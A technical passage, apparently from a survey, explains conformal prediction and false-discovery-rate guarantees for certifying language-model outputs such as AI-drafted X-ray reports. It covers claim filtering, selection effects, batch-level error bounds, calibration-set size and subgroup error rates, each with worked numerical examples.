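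Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA, with at most 20 drafts per prompt. An X-ray report counted as acceptable only if all 14 automatically extracted findings matched the radiologist's, which is stricter than the 12 of 14 required in the Conformal Alignment experiments. Over 100 trials, the average failure rate never exceeded the target on any task. On TriviaQA, stopping rules based on the model's own probabilities produced sets less than half as large as those from a rule that only counted drafts. On the longer texts, counting drafts produced sets of about the same size but wasted more attempts.

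Gui and colleagues object that users must still work out which draft is the good one. A radiologist can check the drafts against the X-ray, although reading seven drafts may take longer than writing one report. A patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom and gets seven conflicting explanations usually can't tell which one is right.

### Deleting doubtful claims

The alternative is to give the user one text and remove whatever is likely to be wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed that this is also a form of coverage. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" follows from any statement that he was born at a particular place in Kentucky. It therefore corresponds to a large set of more specific statements, and it is correct because that set includes the true one, that he was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville. Removing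 detail enlarges the set, just as adding options to the answer does for a multiple-choice question.

In their implementation, GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims. It then writes five more answers to the same prompt, and each claim gets a score based on how many of the five support it. Suppose a calibration answer contains four claims with support counts of five, four, two and one, and only the claim with a count of two is false. The remaining text is free of error once the threshold exceeds two, so that is the answer's calibration score. The filter's threshold is the usual quantile of these scores over all calibration answers. On a new prompt, GPT-4 merges the claims that reach the threshold into a text, and the guarantee is

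$$\mathbb{P}(\text{every remaining claim is true})\ge 1-\alpha .$$

The claim with a count of one disappears too, although it was true. The proof also assumes that merging neither adds nor drops a claim, but GPT-4 can do either. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list of claims next to the merged text so they can compare the two.

Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment was small, with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They labelled GPT-4's claims by hand because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. They split each dataset in half 1,000 times, so each threshold was based on only 25 answers. Correctness closely matched the target on average, but its standard deviation was about nine percentage points.

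Between 25% and 30% of GPT-4's unfiltered short biographies were error-free. The filter raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. Removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points on questions that people had typed into Google. Removing about a tenth had a similar effect on competition mathematics.

Filtering makes answers vaguer, as Gui and colleagues also point out. One biography of a Japanese voice actor originally gave his date and place of birth and named several films and series. Filtering reduced it to the facts that he is a Japanese actor and voice actor known for work in anime and video games. It removed a biography of a Colombian high jumper completely, and the user got a statement of uncertainty with the advice to try a search engine. That output counts as correct because it contains no false claim.

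The guarantee also does not cover omissions. Suppose a draft X-ray report mentions a possible collapsed lung, but only one of the five alternative drafts also mentions it. The filter may delete the finding. If everything left in the report is true, the report counts as a success even if the lung has collapsed.

Claim-by-claim filtering is a particular problem for reasoning, because the filter can keep a true step but delete another step it depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to require that the remaining steps form a coherent argument. A threshold calibrated on mixed topics can also leave some topics far below the target. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès have since developed thresholds that depend on the prompt.

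Because hand-labelling is expensive, Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) calibrate on the model's own responses in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*. They measure how closely each response agrees with the others, and their basic guarantee is that a new response will fall within the typical range at least $1-\alpha$ of the time. A typical response can still be false, since a model may give the same wrong answer nearly every time. To connect agreement with truth, they use earlier batches for which they have a measure of accuracy. They then set a filter that decides which responses to keep, so that a new batch meets a chosen condition with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The condition might be that errors are less severe in the retained responses than in the discarded ones, which still allows individual retained responses to be wrong.

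The most recent work, *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), calibrates the distribution from which the model draws its text, to reduce reliance on repairing finished answers. It also mentions methods that calibrate when a reasoning model should stop thinking or when to reject an AI agent's sequence of actions.

### When the user acts on only some of the cases

Suppose a clinic uses 90% prediction sets for 1,000 cases. If a set contains only one diagnosis, the doctors act on it, and otherwise they order more tests.

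| Prediction set | Cases | Correct answer in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several diagnoses | 600 | 594 | 99% |
| One diagnosis | 400 | 306 | 76.5% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The guarantee holds, yet 94 of the 400 diagnoses that the doctors act on are wrong. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* that a set containing every possible answer can never miss. All the misses therefore fall on the sets that rule out at least one answer. If a share $s$ of cases gets the complete set and the overall miss rate is $\alpha$, the miss rate among the remaining cases is $\alpha/(1-s)$. With $s=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.1$, that is 25%.

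Filtered text has the same problem. If the filter runs on 1,000 prompts at a 90% target and removes everything from 200 of the texts, all 100 permitted failures can be among the other 800. The error rate among those 800 is then 12.5%.

Selection doesn't always reduce coverage. In the MMLU experiment, sets with a single option contained the correct answer close to 90% of the time in most subjects. LLaMA-13B's probabilities were fairly accurate in that experiment, with an average error of 1% to 7% depending on the subject. But the theorem doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for single-option sets, and in Jin and Candès's HIV example, coverage among the selected cases was far below the stated level.

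*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) identifies where the proof of coverage fails. The rank argument needs the new case to be equally likely to be any member of the pool. This is no longer true once we know that the doctors selected the new case, because the pool also contains uncertain calibration cases that they would never have selected. Those cases provide little evidence about how often a confident single diagnosis is wrong.

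### Restoring coverage after selection

Benjamini and Yekutieli had met this problem with confidence intervals and in 2005 proposed the *false coverage rate* (FCR), the expected share of selected cases whose sets miss the truth:

$$\mathrm{FCR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\#\{\text{selected cases whose set misses}\}}{\max(\#\{\text{selected cases}\},1)}\right].$$

One way to control it is to build wider sets when fewer cases are selected. Solomon and colleagues describe InfoSP, a 2025 procedure by Gazin and colleagues that does this while keeping each selected set to a single diagnosis. For each case, InfoSP finds the smallest error level at which the set would shrink to one diagnosis. It selects cases by applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to these levels, then builds their sets at level $\alpha$ times the share of cases selected. If it selects 400 of 1,000 cases at $\alpha=0.1$, it builds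 each set as a 96% set. If it selects only 20, it builds 99.8% sets, so the procedure is very cautious when few cases are clear.

When cases arrive one at a time, a limit on the FCR does not limit the error rate among selected cases. For a single new patient, the FCR is the probability that the doctor selects the patient and the set misses the correct diagnosis. In the clinic's table that is 94 in 1,000, or 9.4%, which meets a 10% limit without any correction. But for a patient the doctor selects, the chance that the set misses the correct diagnosis is 23.5%.

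Jin and Ren therefore ask for *selection-conditional coverage*:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+j}\in C_{n+j}\mid \text{case } j \text{ is selected}\big)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

The JOMI method restores exchangeability by calibrating only on comparable cases. It swaps the new case with each calibration case in turn and checks whether the calibration case would then have been selected. The cases that pass form a *reference set*, and JOMI computes the quantile from their scores alone. Within this set, the rank argument holds again for any selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases.

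Suppose a hospital selects the 20 of 500 new patients with the highest predicted risk. The reference set consists of the past patients whose predicted risk is above that of the highest-ranked new patient who was not selected. About 40 of 1,000 past patients would qualify. If there are no ties, coverage for the selected patients lies between 90% and about 92.4%. With fewer than nine reference cases, a 90% prediction set would have to include every possible outcome.

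In tests on drug discovery and health risk prediction, ordinary prediction sets covered the selected cases too rarely under some selection rules and more often than necessary under others, while JOMI's coverage stayed close to the target. But the corrected sets may no longer be useful. If the clinic's doctors apply JOMI to their 400 single diagnoses, coverage has to rise from 76.5% to 90%, so some patients who were selected because their set contained one diagnosis will end up with a set of two.

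Solomon and colleagues avoid this by choosing the cases and the sets together. The user first states which sets are informative. In their medical example, a set that contains both "healthy" and "sick" is too ambiguous to report, so the patient goes for more tests. Among the remaining patients, the expected share whose set misses the truth is at most $\alpha$.

The procedure looks for the most useful sets that an error limit allows. Suppose there are three possible diagnoses, a set of one or two counts as informative, and the error limit is $\alpha=0.1$. Each informative set's score starts as its probability of containing the correct diagnosis, divided by its size. If the probability is below 90%, the procedure subtracts $\mu$ times the shortfall, and if it is above 90%, the procedure adds $\mu$ times the excess. It reports the set with the highest score if that score is not negative, using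 the smallest $\mu$ that keeps the average error within the limit.

For a patient whose diagnoses have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, the top two together reach 95%, so the procedure reports a set whatever the error penalty. For a patient with 50%, 30% and 20%, the best pair reaches only 80%, but the procedure still reports it at any error penalty from 1/3 to 4. At lower penalties it reports the single diagnosis with a 50% chance of being right. Lower error rates in clear cases offset higher ones in doubtful cases, so the 10% limit applies to the reported patients as a group. In practice the probabilities are estimates, so a calibration step adjusts the decisions to make the FCR guarantee hold for finite samples. In the paper's experiments, the procedure had higher power than the available alternatives, while uncorrected sets exceeded the error limit.

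### Which question each guarantee answers

Coverage methods make an output unspecific enough to be right 90% of the time, while FDR control selects outputs that can be used as they are. The two guarantees can coincide in informative-set selection. Suppose the possible labels for a draft report are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and only the set {acceptable} counts as informative. A selected set then misses the true label exactly when the hospital releases a bad draft, so the false coverage rate equals the false discovery rate.

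A doctor listing diagnoses to rule out can use a set of three diagnoses, and coverage over all patients is a sensible measure of how often the set includes the correct one. A hospital that sends out draft reports without a second reading instead needs a bound on errors among the reports it sends.

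## What does the guarantee say about the batch in hand?

A false discovery rate (FDR) guarantee limits an average over batches, so results on some days can still be very bad. Suppose the false discovery proportion (FDP) is zero on nine days out of ten and 50% on the tenth. The FDR is 5%, but half of the reports released on the tenth day are wrong. Even if every draft is bad, a procedure can meet a 5% target by releasing nothing on 95% of days, although every report it releases on the other days is wrong.

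### How bad can one batch be?

Markov's inequality, a general rule about quantities that are never negative, limits how often bad batches occur. For any error share $t$,

$$\mathbb{P}(\mathrm{FDP}\ge t)\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{FDR}}{t}\ \le\ \frac{\alpha}{t}.$$

With a 5% target, the chance of an FDP of 10% or more is at most one in two, and the chance of 50% or more is at most one in ten. The example with one bad day in ten reaches the second limit, so the FDR alone cannot give a better bound. A hospital relying only on the FDR has to set its target at 0.5% to be 95% confident that the FDP is below 10%, and that takes a much larger calibration set.

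The FDP usually varies much less than in this worst case. If the hospital releases 300 drafts a day, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the FDP is 1.3 percentage points. The FDP exceeds 7% on about one day in 20. It varies more in small batches. With 20 releases a day, at least two are wrong on about one day in four, which makes the FDP at least 10%.

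Correlated errors widen the spread. If each of $R$ released drafts is wrong with probability $q$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the error share is

$$q(1-q)\left[\frac1R+\Big(1-\frac1R\Big)\rho\right].$$

For 300 released drafts and $q=5\%$, a correlation of only 0.05 between errors raises the standard deviation of the fraction of false discoveries from 1.3 to 5 percentage points. Releasing more drafts doesn't help much, because it shrinks only the part of the variance proportional to $1/R$, where $R$ is the number of drafts released.

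Drafts often share a cause of failure, such as a portable scanner whose images the model misreads. Suppose the 1,000 calibration X-rays come from 1,000 different days and all the new ones come from a single day. A 90% coverage guarantee still holds for each new patient, because each one, taken alone, is exchangeable with the calibration cases. But the misses are concentrated on the days when the hospital uses that scanner. The FDR theorem for conformal selection requires exchangeability given the other new cases, and this clustering violates it.

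Katsevich and Ramdas (2018) note in *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion* that, for ordinary hypothesis tests, stronger dependence may leave the mean of the FDP almost unchanged while its variance grows. Kluger and Owen (2021) warn in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion* that the FDP can have a wide right tail even when its mean is below the target. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026) cites two 2026 results showing that the mean, which is the FDR, can also exceed the target when the test statistics are correlated and normally distributed. Dobriban showed this for two-sided tests, and Lei showed that the FDR can exceed any fixed multiple of the target.

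In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* (2025), Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues measured how much the number of false findings varies across biological datasets with nothing to discover. They simulated some datasets and shuffled the labels in real ones, so that every finding was false. At a 5% target, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure reported nothing in more than 95% of the DNA methylation datasets, as its guarantee requires. But when features were correlated, it reported up to 20% of all features in some of the remaining datasets. In metabolite datasets, which had about 65 features each, it sometimes reported about 85% of the features.

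Kanduri and colleagues were challenging a common intuition among biologists that hundreds of findings cannot all be false. The same intuition could mislead a hospital, because if errors are strongly correlated, a long list of approved drafts is no evidence that most of them are right.

### Three averages of the same errors

In selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, researchers often measure errors by the marginal FDR, $\mathbb{E}[V]/\mathbb{E}[R]$, where $V$ is the number of wrong outputs among the $R$ released. Statisticians also use the *positive false discovery rate*, $\mathbb{E}[V/R\mid R>0]$, which excludes batches with no releases.

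The FDR and these two rates can differ widely on the same records. Suppose a hospital has three kinds of day:

| Share of days | Drafts released | Drafts wrong | FDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 10% | 400 | 60 | 15% |

The FDR is 2.3%, the positive FDR is 4.6% and the marginal FDR is 8.5%. Over 100 days, the hospital releases 8,000 reports and 680 of them are wrong, so the marginal FDR is the right figure for counting affected patients. A doctor who wants to know what to expect on a day when reports arrive needs the positive FDR. None of the three rules out the days when 15% of the released reports are wrong.

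If every draft is bad, the marginal and positive rates are both 100% for any procedure that ever releases something, which Gui and colleagues give as Benjamini and Hochberg's reason for preferring the FDR. A method that controls the marginal rate must therefore allow for failure, as COIN does by making its guarantee hold only with a stated probability over calibration sets. Gui and colleagues also cite the statistician John Storey's objection that the marginal FDR cannot control how $V$ and $R$ behave together. In the example, the 8.5% does not show that most of the errors fall on the busiest days.

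When the threshold is fixed and cases are independent draws from one population, the marginal and positive rates both equal the probability that a released draft is wrong. The FDR is nearly the same if the procedure almost always releases something. The three rates differ more when the threshold or the mix of cases changes from batch to batch.

### One calibration set, used for months

For prediction sets, the lasting error from an unlucky calibration set has a known distribution.

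The threshold is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ calibration scores, with $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. True coverage is the share of the whole population whose score is no higher than that threshold. If we replace each calibration score by its percentile in the population, the percentiles of independent cases are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, whatever the model. Coverage is therefore the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta distribution:

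$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y\in C(X)\mid \text{calibration set}\big)\ \sim\ \mathrm{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k).$$

Its mean is $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. The usual guarantee controls only this mean, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, while the lower tail gives the frequency of bad calibrations. For a 90% target, the formula gives these values:

| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
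|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 points | 19.7% |
| 50 | 4.1 points | 11.2% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | below 0.001% |

A batch of $m$ new patients adds chance variation of its own. Song and colleagues derive the variance of the share of patients whose set misses the correct answer. Apart from a small rounding term, it is

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\left[\frac1m+\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\frac{1}{n+2}\right].$$

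This is the earlier formula for correlated errors with $\rho=1/(n+2)$. The misses are correlated because the patients share a calibration set, even if the patients themselves are unrelated. With 100 calibration cases and 500 new patients, the standard deviation of the miss rate is 3.3 percentage points, and adding more patients cannot bring it below about 3.

Selection procedures have the same problem, but there is no equally simple formula for them because their threshold also depends on the batch. If a threshold lets through 600 of 1,000 calibration drafts and 30 of those 600 are wrong, the observed error share is 5%, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be close to 7%, and it would stay there until the hospital recalibrated.

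### The critique from medicine

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that this problem undermines a common reason given for using conformal prediction in medicine, where labelled cases are scarce. Advocates often stress that conformal guarantees hold for calibration sets of any size. This is true of coverage averaged over many fresh calibration sets, but a clinic typically calibrates once and uses the same threshold for every later patient, so it needs good coverage from the one set it has.

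Kladny and colleagues tested a model trained on 10,000 examples to sort microscope images of colon tissue into nine types. They calibrated it many times, with sets of 10 to 200 images, and measured the coverage each set produced. Average coverage was above the 90% target, as the theory predicts. With 10 calibration images, however, 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%, and such shortfalls disappeared only with 200 images. Kladny and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for a single calibration set exists, but consider it informative only for very large sets. They fear that clinicians will trust calibration sets that are too small and misdiagnose patients as a result.

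The 19% is almost exactly what the Beta distribution predicts for 10 cases, so the experiment confirms the theory. The dispute is about how people present and use the theory. A defender can reply that a hospital can plan for a risk whose distribution is known. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), for instance, uses the Beta distribution to calculate how many calibration cases a given confidence level requires.

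Whether the necessary sets are "very large" depends on the disease. For a 90% target, 1,000 cases give coverage of at least 88.4% with 95% confidence, and 100 cases give at least 84.8%. Many hospitals could collect 1,000 labelled chest X-rays, but few could find 1,000 patients with a rare disease. The critique is therefore strongest for rare diseases and for small groups of patients that need their own threshold.

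The estimated shortfall in coverage also depends on the formula used. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) gives a simple bound on how far coverage can fall below the target. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall is at most $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. For 100 cases and 95% confidence, this bound is 12 percentage points, while the exact distribution gives only about five.

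The hospital can also build in a safety margin. With 100 calibration cases, the standard method uses the 91st smallest score. If the hospital uses the 96th instead, coverage is at least 90% for more than 95% of calibration sets, but average coverage rises to about 95%, which requires larger prediction sets. With 1,000 cases, an average of about 91.5% is enough to give the same assurance. With fewer than 29, even the largest calibration score is too low a threshold to ensure 90% coverage for 95% of calibration sets. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) develops a guarantee of this kind for engineering models and provides software for it.

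Kladny and colleagues exempt several methods with high-probability guarantees, including learn-then-test and risk-controlling prediction sets. COIN and Conformal Language Modeling also state their guarantees in this form. Conformal Alignment does not, so the objection applies to it as much as to ordinary prediction sets. These replies don't address the worry about presentation, since a "90%" label looks the same whether it rests on 10 calibration cases or 10,000.

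### Bounding the error share of today's batch

A high-probability guarantee of this kind limits the long-run error rate for one calibration set, but today's batch can still be worse than the long run. Song and colleagues bound the FDP of the batch itself. They construct a curve $\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}(t)$ such that

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\mathrm{FDP}(t)\le\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}(t)\ \text{ for every threshold } t\Big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

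where $t$ is the largest p-value that the hospital accepts.

The number of released drafts is known, so we only need to bound how many of them are bad. If the hospital knew the label of every new draft, it could rank the calibration and new drafts together, with the bad ones first, in order of predicted quality, and the acceptable ones after them. A new draft's position among the calibration drafts gives an "oracle" p-value. For a bad draft, this equals the p-value the hospital actually computes, apart from random tie-breaking. The number of bad drafts released at threshold $t$ is therefore at most the number of oracle p-values at or below $t$.

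Nobody can compute the oracle p-values, but under exchangeability every ordering of old and new drafts is equally likely, so their joint distribution is known. A computer can simulate it by drawing 1,500 random numbers, treating 1,000 as calibration cases and 500 as new ones, and computing the ranks. After many repetitions, the program chooses a curve $G(t)$ that stays above the simulated share of oracle p-values at every threshold in 90% of them. With $R(t)$ released drafts and $m$ new ones, the bound is

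$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}(t)=\frac{m\,G(t)}{\max(R(t),1)}.$$

An earlier method added the same margin at every threshold. Song and colleagues let the margin shrink where the simulated curves vary less, which makes the bound tighter at the small p-values that matter for selection.

Suppose the hospital releases 300 of 500 drafts at a threshold of 0.03. On average, 15 oracle p-values fall below 0.03, with a standard deviation of nearly five. A 90% bound for this threshold alone would be about 21 errors, or 7% of the released drafts. A bound that covers all thresholds at once has to be higher. If it is three standard deviations above the average, it allows 29 errors, or almost 10%. That is higher than the 5% on an FDR label, but the hospital can then state with 90% confidence that fewer than one in ten of today's reports are wrong.

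Song and colleagues tested the method on DAVIS, a dataset of 30,060 pairs of drugs and disease targets. They used a small neural network to predict how strongly each drug binds to its target, aiming to select pairs with binding strength above the 80th percentile for that target. In 92 of 100 runs, the bound was above the true FDP at every threshold, consistent with the guaranteed 90%. Song and colleagues acknowledge that covering all thresholds makes the bound loose at any single one, including the one that Benjamini-Hochberg would choose.

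The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. If a hospital uses one set for 200 batches, the bound may hold for fewer than 180 of them, because an unlucky set can make it fail for many batches. A single calibration set can make small p-values too common. To correct this, Song and colleagues describe adjusted p-values that, with high probability, are valid for the particular set in use.

### Changing the target after seeing the results

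The ordinary FDR guarantee holds for a target fixed in advance. Analysts are often tempted to start at 5%, see that few outputs pass, and try 10%. Either target would have been valid if fixed in advance, but the choice between them depends on the same random variation that produces false discoveries.

The guarantee can fail if the analyst chooses the target after seeing which drafts pass. Suppose each batch is a single bad draft with a p-value uniform between 0 and 1. At a fixed 5% target, the procedure releases the draft in 5% of batches, so the FDR is 5%. If the analyst instead raises the target from 5% in five-point steps until the draft passes, every draft is eventually released and the error share is always 100%. But if the analyst reports the final target as the error rate, the reported rates average only 52.5%.

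Song and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the drug data. Their hypothetical analyst wanted to select at least 5% of the test pairs and raised the target from 5%, five percentage points at a time, until the selection was large enough. The final target understated the true FDP, but the simultaneous bound stayed above it. That bound holds for all thresholds at once, so it remains valid even if the analyst chooses the threshold after seeing the results.

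Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, allow the same freedom with a weaker guarantee. They replace p-values with *e-values*, for which large numbers are evidence that an output is acceptable. Each draft gets a score $S$ that rises with its predicted quality if the draft is bad and is close to zero if it is acceptable. A new draft has no label yet, so the hospital computes its score $\hat S$ as if the draft were bad. The e-value of draft $j$ is its score divided by $\bar S_j$, the average of the $n$ calibration scores and the draft's own score:

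$$E_j=\frac{\hat S_{n+j}}{\bar S_j}.$$

If the hospital releases the $k$ drafts with the largest e-values, the smallest of which is $E_{(k)}$, it declares an error level of

$$\hat\alpha_k=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{m}{k\,E_{(k)}}\right\}.$$

Suppose that among 500 drafts the 200th largest e-value is 50 and the 300th is 25. The hospital can release 200 drafts with a declared level of 5% or 300 with a declared level of 6.7%, and can decide after seeing both options. The guarantee is

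$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{FDP}}{\hat\alpha}\right]\le 1.$$

The proof shows that, whatever level the hospital picks, the ratio is at most an average of $m$ quantities that do not depend on that level and each have an expected value of one. P-values lack this property. On the analyst's ladder, the expected ratio is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{20}$, or about 3.6, and it grows without limit as the steps get finer.

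The false discovery proportion (FDP) in that batch can still exceed a declared level of 5%. If the hospital declares 5% every day, the guarantee is just an ordinary FDR guarantee of 5%, which allows the example with one terrible day in ten. When the declared level varies, the chance that the FDP is at least ten times the declared level is at most one in ten, by Markov's inequality.

The average declared level can also be lower than the FDR. Suppose half of all batches have a declared level of 10% and no errors, and the other half have a declared level of 50% and contain only errors. The ratios are 0 and 2, which average 1, so the guarantee holds, but the declared levels average 30% and the FDR is 50%. Zhu and Simeone describe the average declared level as an approximate upper bound on the FDR, but the approximation is good only when the level varies little between batches.

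In Zhu and Simeone's experiments on student job placements and sensor readings, the ratio of actual to declared errors averaged close to one for their e-value method. Declaring the Benjamini-Hochberg level after the fact pushed the average above one. High-probability bounds of the kind Song and colleagues propose kept it below one but were much more conservative. The e-value method always selected the required minimum number of cases, which conformal selection with a fixed target often failed to do. In some individual runs, the false discovery proportion was higher than the declared level. Zhu and Simeone prove that the chance of exceeding that level by any fixed margin goes to zero as the calibration set and the batch both grow, but they don't bound that chance for a batch of a particular size.

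## What can one patient or user conclude from a certified output?

A patient may learn that an AI system drafted their X-ray report and that the hospital certified it at a false discovery rate (FDR) of 5%. Someone who knows nothing else about the report can conclude that it has about a 95% chance of being right. *The edge of discovery* (Soloff, Xiang and Fithian, 2022) describes the FDR as the chance that a randomly picked discovery is false, with batches that contain no discoveries counting as zero. But patients also know their age and medical history, and the hospital knows how highly the predictor rated their draft. Either kind of information can move the chance of an error far from 5%.

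### Groups with different error rates

Suppose a hospital has certified 1,000 reports, 900 for patients in a majority group and 100 for patients in a minority. Radiologists check them all and find that 18 of the majority's reports and 32 of the minority's are wrong. The overall error rate is 5%, as stated on the label, but the rate is 2% for the majority and 32% for the minority. A minority patient who trusts the label therefore expects one report in 20 to be wrong, when the real figure is almost one in three.

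Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous Inference*, shows the same effect in real data. Researchers had scanned the brains of six dyslexic and six non-dyslexic children, measuring how fluid diffuses at 15,443 locations. For each location they computed a z-value comparing the two groups. If the groups did not differ there, the z-value should follow a standard normal distribution. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a 10% target selected the 198 locations with a z-value of at least 3.02.

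Efron then split the brain into front and back halves of about equal size and ran the procedure on each. The front half had 281 findings, because its threshold fell to 2.69. The back half had none, although it had contained nine of the 198 findings in the pooled analysis.

Pooling had been too lenient for the back half and too strict for the front. A standard normal value exceeds 3.02 about once in 790 draws, so about 10 of the roughly 7,700 locations in the back half should pass by chance. Nine did, which is no evidence of any real difference. In the front half, 189 passed, again with about 10 expected by chance, so the estimated error share there was only 5%. The procedure could therefore lower the front threshold and add 92 findings before the estimate reached 10%.

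Efron also warns against taking the 281 findings at face value. The z-values in the front half are about 0.35 higher on average, and the shift runs across their whole range. The cause could be scanner bias or a general difference between the two groups of children. Either way, a high value in the front half is less remarkable than it would be under the standard normal distribution. When Efron estimated the chance distribution from the data in each half, most of the front half's apparent advantage disappeared.

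### From the pooled rate to a group's rate

Efron's formula connects the two analyses. It uses the *local false discovery rate*, the probability that an output is wrong given its own score. Let $W$ mean that the output is wrong, $A$ that it belongs to group A, and $s$ its score. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\mathbb{P}(W\mid A,s)=\frac{\mathbb{P}(A\mid W,s)\,\mathbb{P}(W\mid s)}{\mathbb{P}(A\mid s)},$$

and therefore

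$$\mathrm{lfdr}_A(s)=\mathrm{lfdr}(s)\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}(A\mid W,s)}{\mathbb{P}(A\mid s)}.$$

The fraction is the group's share of the wrong outputs at score $s$ divided by its share of all outputs at that score. The formula also holds if we replace "has score $s$" with "passed the threshold", and we can check that version against the hospital's counts. The minority has 32 of the 50 errors, or 64%, but only 10% of the certified reports. The ratio is 6.4, and multiplying it by the overall error rate of 5% gives 32%. For the majority, the ratio is 36% over 90%, or 0.4, which gives 2%.

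The formula is most useful for groups that are too small to analyze alone. In one of Efron's simulations, the group had about 50 of 5,000 cases. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate from those 50 cases alone would be about ten times as variable as the pooled estimate. Multiplying the pooled estimate by an estimated ratio gave a result only 1.6 times as variable as the pooled estimate near the scores that mattered.

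The gain depends on assuming that chance findings in the small group have the same distribution as chance findings elsewhere. For draft reports, this would mean that wrong drafts about infants have the same distribution of scores as wrong drafts about adults. The assumption fails if the model is unusually overconfident about infants, which is when infants most need a separate figure.

### Does splitting the analysis weaken the overall guarantee?

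Statisticians have traditionally been wary of dividing one set of tests into several. Applying a 5% familywise limit separately to each half of the tests roughly doubles the chance of at least one false discovery.

Efron argues that false discovery rates largely avoid this problem because they are rates. If 5% of the certified reports are wrong in group A and 5% in group B, then 5% are wrong in the two groups combined, whatever their sizes. The reverse does not hold, since a combined rate of 5% is compatible with 2% in one group and 32% in the other.

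The proof is exact when the rate is a probability for a randomly drawn case. When the rate is the expected false discovery proportion of a batch, Efron's result is an approximation for large numbers of discoveries. In his simulations, separate Benjamini-Hochberg analyses also kept the combined rate at its target, but he had no proof for them. The result can fail when discoveries are rare. Suppose every draft in both groups is bad and each group's procedure independently releases something in 5% of batches. At least one group then releases something in 9.75% of batches, and everything released is wrong, so the combined FDR is 9.75%. With two groups, the combined FDR cannot exceed twice the target, because the combined error proportion is at most the sum of the two separate ones.

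The main drawback of splitting is lower precision, since each group has fewer cases. Efron describes this as a trade-off, because pooling can give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Calibrating each group separately involves the same trade-off and also requires the hospital to decide in advance which groups matter.

### Outputs near the threshold

Even within one group, certified outputs differ in quality. Suppose the hospital certifies 300 of 500 drafts at a 5% target, accepting p-values up to 0.03. Conformal p-values count bad calibration cases as a share of the whole calibration set, so about 1% of calibration cases are bad and fall between p-values of 0.01 and 0.02. In a batch of 500, we should expect about five bad drafts in that range and about five in each of the ranges on either side. But the number of certified drafts in each range can differ widely, so the share of them that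 are bad can too.

| p-value | Certified drafts | Expected errors | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.01 | 240 | 5 | 2% |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 45 | 5 | 11% |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| All certified | 300 | 15 | 5% |

The last column approximates the local false discovery rate in each range. Patients whose drafts barely passed face a one-in-three chance of an error, but their drafts get the same 5% label as all the others that passed.

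Soloff and colleagues adapted a simulation from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper. In some settings, the last discovery on the list was false more than 30% of the time when the target false discovery rate was 5%, and more than half the time when it was 20%. The procedure was still working as intended, because it only has to control the average share of false discoveries across the list.

Surprisingly, a better predictor can widen the gap. Soloff and colleagues study a family of examples in which the share of true discoveries with a p-value below $t$ is $t^\theta$, so a smaller $\theta$ means better separation between good and bad. If the average error share above the threshold is $\varphi$, their formulas imply that the error rate right at the threshold is

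$$\frac{\varphi}{\varphi+\theta(1-\varphi)}.$$

When certified outputs have an average error rate of 5%, an output that only just qualifies has about a 10% chance of being wrong for $\theta=0.5$ and a 34% chance for $\theta=0.1$. The chance is higher for $\theta=0.1$ because correct and incorrect outputs are better separated. Many certified outputs are then almost certainly correct, which keeps the average low and lets the procedure keep adding poor ones until the average reaches the target.

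This matters for decisions because the hospital can leave out the weakest drafts. Suppose one wrong report does as much harm as 19 correct reports do good. In the table, the harm from the 15 wrong reports then cancels the benefit of the 285 correct ones, so releasing them all brings no net benefit. If the hospital had released only the drafts with p-values up to 0.01, it would have released 235 correct reports and five wrong ones, for a net gain worth 140 correct reports. In general, if a wrong report does $\lambda$ times as much harm as a correct one does good, a draft is worth releasing only when its local false discovery rate is at most $1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=19$, that limit is 5% for each draft, which is much stricter than 5% on average.

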